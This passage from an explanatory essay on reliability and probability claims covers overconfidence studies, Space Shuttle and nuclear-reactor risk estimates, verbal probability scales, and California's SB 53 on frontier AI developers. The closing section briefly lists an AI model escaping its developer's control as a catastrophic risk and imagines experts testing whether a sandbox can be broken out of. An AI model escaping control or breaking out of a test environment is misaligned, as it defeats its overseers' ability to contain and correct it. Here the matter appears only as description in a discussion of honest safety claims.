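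The participants might have misunderstood probabilities, so the researchers next asked for odds. Participants saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and said which was more common in the United States. The table's figure for 1,000 to 1 comes from a repeat of this experiment, in which the researchers first gave a twenty-minute lecture on what odds mean.

| Stated odds of being right | Share right if well calibrated | Share actually right |
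|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | about 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | about 83% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% or more | 85–90% |

Someone who gives odds of a million to one should be wrong about once in a million answers, but these people were wrong about once in eight. They seem to have meant these odds, because 39 out of 42 were willing to bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Together they would have lost more than $140.

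Quizzes may exaggerate overconfidence. Plous notes that general knowledge questions seem to produce a lot of it, and that people who get more than 80% of answers right are often underconfident. The experiments do show that people can feel certain and still be wrong one time in ten, and that "a million to one" may mean little more than "a thousand to one". But an inspector can't use them to work out how much to discount an engineer's "one in a million".

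### Experts and feedback

Experts are much better calibrated in some fields than in others. When American weather forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Expert bridge players and professional bookmakers are also well calibrated, but physicians who estimated the chance that patients had pneumonia were badly overconfident. Plous points out that the forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers get regular feedback. A forecaster, for example, knows by the next evening whether it rained.

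Engineers have made the same kind of mistake as the physicians. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) describes an experiment in which expert engineers predicted how high a builder could raise an embankment before it collapsed. Their answers fell into two groups, one too high and the other too low, and the true height lay outside the 95% limits of both.

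More information doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more accurate. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a case study of a patient in four instalments, and asked the same questions about him after each one. Their confidence rose steadily as they read, but their accuracy hardly changed. A 600-page safety report may affect its readers in the same way, particularly if most of it has little to do with the main risk.

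Strigini argues that nobody can become an expert judge of reliability without seeing many similar systems and learning how each one turned out. To trust an engineer's intuition that a product fails less than once in a billion hours, we would want her to have seen several similar products that demonstrably failed that rarely, and almost no engineer has.

The valve's inspector has the same difficulty with much less extreme claims. If the valve has to act once a year and she judges that it fails once in 10,000 demands, she will almost certainly retire without seeing a failure, even if the true figure is one in 1,000. Her confidence is just as hard to check. By the rule of three, she would need to make 300 claims with 99% confidence, and have all of them prove true, to show that such claims are wrong no more than 1% of the time. A forecaster can collect 300 results in a year, but the inspector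 can't.

Assessors can get some practice by predicting things they will soon find out, such as how many seconds the valve will take to close next month or how many faults an outside reviewer will find. If an assessor predicts these badly, there is little reason to trust her on rare failures. Accurate predictions are some evidence of skill, but she could be good at predicting common faults and still be bad at predicting rare ones.

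### The space shuttle

When the space shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100, according to the space news site collectSPACE. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about three centuries and expected one accident.

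Shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been. The actual result of exactly two losses is about 260,000 times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

But one in 100 was probably too low for the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, used thirty years of experience and the latest risk model to calculate how dangerous the shuttle had been at different times. According to collectSPACE, the study found a one in nine chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and a one in ten chance on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the *Challenger* disaster.

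On those figures, the chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed was about 7%. NASA may have been very lucky, or the later estimate may be somewhat too high. Either way, 24 successes were not good evidence for the managers' figure, because by the rule of three they only support an upper limit of about one in eight on the failure rate.

New rockets generally fail more often than their makers calculate. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flying have removed many of its early faults. The calculated failure probability can therefore be about right for the hundredth flight but much too low for the first.

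Plous asks whether NASA was really so confident or just needed to appear so. This matters for prevention because practice at making predictions can't help a manager who already knows his figure is too optimistic. NASA had also resisted analysis that might have corrected its figure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

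### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers do use this kind of analysis. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, they list the sequences of failures that could badly damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the frequencies. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, gives recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The average is about one core damage accident per 20,000 years of a reactor's operation.

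The actual record is worse, but how much worse depends on what counts as an accident.

| Who counted | What they counted | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | any reactor ever connected to the grid, Fukushima as three | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | commercial reactors with significant melting, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju | the same, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,500 |
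| Kaiser (2012) | only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one | 3 | about 1 in 5,000 |

The figures for Cochran and Kaiser come from Siu and colleagues, and the others come from Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own years of operation to the total. That is consistent, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish a historical database of rated accidents, so researchers have to compile their own lists of accidents.

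These choices change how strongly the record conflicts with the calculations. If every reactor in the world had matched the calculated American average of one accident in 20,000 years, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4%, and the chance of six or more about one in 7,000. The American record alone is only weak evidence against the calculations, since an accident in 3,840 reactor-years had a 17% chance of happening at that average.

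Siu and colleagues reject worldwide statistics as a basis for regulating American plants, because anyone who relies on them is equating a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's with a plant in Ohio and ignoring the improvements owners have made since earlier accidents. They accept that a large gap between the statistics and the calculations can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

They are right that no single rate fits every plant. But Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that if accidents at other kinds of reactor are no evidence about this one, then neither are those reactors' years of safe operation. Confidence in this reactor's safety then depends mainly on the calculation.

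Risk estimates can also be too low because of what they leave out. According to a report by the US National Academies, Japanese reactor assessments included only events inside the plant, so they did not estimate the risk from a tsunami. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticises the assumption that emergencies occur independently of the state of a reactor's safeguards. One careless repair could both start an emergency and disable the pump needed to control it.

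### Using the record to judge a new claim

Before reading the argument for a new claim, an assessor can use a record of past claims to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The shuttle and the reactors show that this chance is not negligible, but she can't use them to calculate it, because they are well known partly because they went wrong. Reliability claims about airliners, by contrast, have mostly held up. To calculate the chance, she needs a list compiled by a fixed rule, such as every failure rate that valve makers submitted to a regulator in a given decade.

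Suppose she finds 40 reports on valves that have since been in service long enough to check the claimed failure rate, and in eight of these the valve failed more than ten times as often as claimed. Using the rule for predicting the next trial, she adds one to the eight and two to the 40, which gives a chance of 9/42, or about one in five, that the next report is wrong by that much.

She then adjusts this for whatever distinguishes the new report from the others. Suppose an independent reviewer has checked it and found nothing seriously wrong. From past experience, such reviewers find a serious mistake in 60% of bad reports and wrongly object to 10% of good ones. A bad report therefore has a 40% chance of passing and a good one 90%. The odds that this report is wrong were one to four, so they become

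1/4 × 0.4/0.9 = 1/9,

which is a probability of 10%. If all 40 of the earlier reports had passed a similar review, she should make no adjustment, because the starting estimate already reflects it.

She can do the same with test results. Suppose the report claims one failure in 10,000 demands, and the valve has since passed 300 realistic tests. If a flawed report would mean that the valve fails once in 100 demands, the tests reduce the 10% chance of a flawed report to about 0.6%. If it would mean one failure in 1,000, they reduce it only to about 8%, because such a valve would usually pass 300 tests too. She can then use the result as the chance of a flawed argument in the formula for combining a report's figure with doubts about the report.

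The list probably makes extreme claims look better than they are. It includes only reports that could be checked against later service, and nobody can check a claim of one failure in a billion. The assessor should start with more doubt about such a claim, though she can't work out from the list how much more.

Raju describes a similar method for estimating an accident rate in one country. He starts with the accident record of the rest of the world and adjusts it using another sign of the country's safety, such as its record of minor incidents. For example, suppose the rest of the world has had eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the country has minor incidents half as often. The 15,000 reactor-years then count as 30,000. If the country also has 500 accident-free reactor-years of its own, the combined record is eight accidents in 30,500 reactor-years, or about one every 3,800 reactor-years.

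Almost all of the improvement comes from adjusting for minor incidents, and very little from the country's own clean record. The adjustment is also the easiest part to get wrong, because a country whose operators hide minor incidents will look safer than one whose operators report them.

### Words that stand for numbers

People often state such estimates in words, which can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

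Some organisations have therefore given such words fixed meanings. The table compares terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, with those in a 2015 directive for the US intelligence services.

| IPCC | Probability | US intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% | almost certain | 95–99% |
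| very likely | 90–100% | very likely | 80–95% |
| likely | 66–100% | likely | 55–80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while the IPCC calls it "likely". Readers who haven't seen the scale have to guess what the term means. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms on people in 24 countries and found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words.

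Both organisations also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its 2021 report calls it virtually certain that heatwaves and other hot extremes have become more frequent and intense over most land since the 1950s, and says with high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main reason. The American directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

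This works less well for very rare failures. Downer remarks that it makes little sense for nuclear experts to say they are "modestly" sure that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. If they are only modestly sure, someone deciding whether to live near a plant can't treat the chance of a meltdown as extraordinarily small.

The scales are also too coarse for most safeguards. On the IPCC's scale, a valve that is "virtually certain" to close might fail once in 100 demands or once in a million. The owner should give a number, preferably as a count of events. Strigini cites research in which people who made serious errors with probabilities answered the same questions correctly when they saw numbers of cases. So "one emergency in 50" is probably clearer than "a probability of 0.02".

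The number shouldn't be more precise than the evidence, either. Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage 5.09 times in ten million years. According to Siu and colleagues, the uncertainty in such results is typically a factor of ten or more, so the evidence doesn't support the digits after the decimal point.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Officials may worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit any doubt. Downer quotes a head of the FAA who told the US Senate that when his agency calls an airline safe, "it is safe to fly. There is no gray area."

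Experiments suggest that admitting doubt usually reduces trust only slightly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with nearly 6,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics, such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of uncertainty. When the statement was a range of numbers, people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source about as much as they did without it. Vague warnings in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more, though still not by much.

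Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared a persuasive message about nuclear power with a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties as well as benefits. British readers found the balanced message more trustworthy, especially if they had started out neutral or opposed to nuclear power, and these are the readers a plant's owner most needs to convince.

In these studies people judged a message soon after reading it, before anything had gone wrong. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) looked at what happens after mistakes, by having participants use temperature forecasts to decide whether to spend money salting icy roads and then showing them the actual temperature. Those who also saw the probability of frost made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, even when the forecasts were less accurate. This makes sense, because frost after a forecast of a 30% chance isn't an obvious mistake,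 while a single accident proves that "cannot fail" was false. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that NASA's early assurances worsened the public's loss of confidence after *Challenger*.

A seller who admits doubt can still lose a buyer to a competitor who says "cannot fail", and no experiment shows that honest sellers always win. That is a good reason for buyers and regulators to ask every seller for the same details.

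### Rewriting the owner's claim

The valve's owner first said, "The valve cannot fail." He can turn this into a claim his evidence supports by adding one thing at a time.

**Function.** The valve has to stop the gas within ten seconds of the pressure passing 100 bar. Stating this also makes clear that the claim covers the sensor and controller, because the valve can't close without a signal.

The evidence covers full flow, dry gas and temperatures between −10 and 40 degrees, over the next five years. If the owner leaves these conditions and the period out of his claim, people will assume that it also applies outside them, such as when the gas is wet or the temperature is below −10 degrees.

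**Rate.** He has to drop the claim that the failure rate is zero, because his safety case put the total at about 1.7 failures per 100 demands. He can claim a rate of no more than one in 50. This sounds worse than "cannot fail", but the valve is no less reliable than before.

**Confidence.** The safety case supports at least 85% confidence in that limit.

**Evidence and assumptions.** He should mention the 300 tests at full flow, because they support the weakest part of the argument, and leave out the 1,000 tests with the gas off. He should also list the assumptions that someone at the plant could break. Staff have to change the seals every year, and a moisture meter has to stop production when the gas is wet.

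Suppose the plant also has a fallback, a relief valve that opens at 110 bar and sends the gas to a flare. The owner should mention the valve and say whether anyone has tested it at full flow. Otherwise a listener may treat it as a second safeguard with a known reliability.

**Withdrawal.** Finally, he says what would make him take the claim back. A single failure wouldn't prove it false, since valves of this type have a 39% chance of jamming at least once in five years. But if the valve closed too slowly in one of the first year's monthly tests without being jammed, the upper limit on the total would rise to about 2.2 failures per 100 demands, and the evidence would no longer support a claim of one in 50.

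The whole claim might then read:

> For the next five years, the shutdown system will stop the gas within ten seconds of the pressure passing 100 bar, at full flow, with dry gas, between −10 and 40 degrees. We expect it to fail in no more than one emergency in 50. We are at least 85% confident of that figure, mainly because of 300 tests at full flow without a failure, trials of the new sensor, and monthly tests. We assume that we will change the seals every year and that the moisture meter will stop production when the gas is wet. If the system fails, a relief valve should open at 110 bar, but we have not tested it at full flow. If the system fails in a test or an emergency, if we miss a test or a seal change, or if anyone modifies the system, we will withdraw this claim until we have reviewed it.

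An inspector can now disagree with a particular part of the claim. She might ask who checks the moisture meter, or whether wet gas could also make the relief valve stick. If emergencies happen about once a year, she can work out that the relief valve might have to act once in 50 years, and decide whether an untested valve is good enough.

A visitor doesn't need all this detail. Instead of saying "cannot fail", the owner could take a few more seconds and tell her, "It has worked in all 300 realistic tests. It may still fail about once in 50 emergencies, so we also have a relief valve, which we haven't fully tested."

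### Critics who are certain

A critic who says that the valve is "certain to fail" leaves out the same things as the owner. If the valve fails once in 50 emergencies and emergencies happen once a year, it has about a 10% chance of failing in the next five years, so the critic's statement is badly wrong over that period. The chance rises to 95% over the next 150 years, which makes the statement nearly true.

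Raju's paper shows how a critic with a good point can overstate it. He compares the accident record with the accident frequencies that companies calculate for new reactors such as the AP1000. Indian officials gave a frequency of one in ten million per reactor-year for one plant. In Raju's simplest model, the record rules out a frequency that low with 99.9999999999999999999996% confidence. He warns that this percentage is specific to the model but says the conclusion holds under any reasonable change to it.

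One of his changes lets reactors become safer over time, but by a factor of 50 at most since the early commercial plants. The AP1000's calculated frequency is about 1,000 times lower than the historical average, so this limit comes close to assuming that Westinghouse is wrong. He tells readers that they can choose another limit, and Westinghouse may well be wrong. A thousandfold improvement is an extraordinary claim, and the record is a good reason to demand strong evidence for it. But most of the accidents happened in designs very unlike the AP1000, and if there is even a 5% chance that they are poor evidence about its safety, nearly all of those nines disappear.

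Downer's conclusion is more cautious and easier to defend. He argues that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are *likely* to be less reliable than official assessments predict.

Strigini gives a reason to trust pessimists somewhat more than optimists when a system has to be extremely reliable. An engineer who says that a project will miss its target may have watched several others miss theirs, whereas hardly anyone has seen a system operate enough to know that it met such a target. That experience supports her claim that the project will probably miss its target, but not a claim that the system is bound to fail next year.

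A critic of the valve could meet the same standard as its owner by saying something like this:

> Someone tested 50 valves of this type at full flow, once each, and four stuck. Unless yours is different, I expect it to fail about once in 12 emergencies. I will withdraw this estimate if it passes 60 tests at full flow.

If the critic's figure were right, the valve would have less than a 1% chance of passing 60 such tests. The owner's valve has passed 300, so the critic should withdraw the figure. A critic who points out only that nobody has tested the relief valve has to be right about that, but doesn't have to predict anything.

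### A legal standard for AI developers

Fraud and advertising law already covers some false claims about safety. California has gone further for the most powerful AI models with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars *frontier developers*, roughly those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it.

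The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and must not mislead people about whether they follow it.

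An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its test environment cannot reach the internet, sincerely believes this, and is wrong. It acted in good faith, but whether the statement was reasonable would presumably depend on what the developer had checked. Its defence would be weak if nobody had tried to connect to an outside address, which takes seconds, but strong if outside experts had tried for a month to break out and failed, at least if the developer had described their tests accurately.

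A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a gas valve passed all 1,000 of its tests, but the gas was off each time. An owner who knows this and tells buyers only that the valve passed every test would mislead most of them. An AI developer who reports that a model passed every safety test, without mentioning that the tests left out its most dangerous abilities, might similarly be making a misleading statement under SB 53.

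Only California's attorney general can sue under these provisions, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have been publicly penalized for a false or misleading statement. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its framework was worded ambiguously about when those safeguards applied. The dispute was about whether the company had followed its framework, but it shows that a promise is hard to enforce if its conditions aren't clear.

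SB 53 could also encourage vagueness, because a company that says "we take safety seriously" runs less legal risk than one that publishes a failure rate, a confidence level and the tests behind them. The law partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give a number or to say in advance what evidence would make them withdraw a claim.
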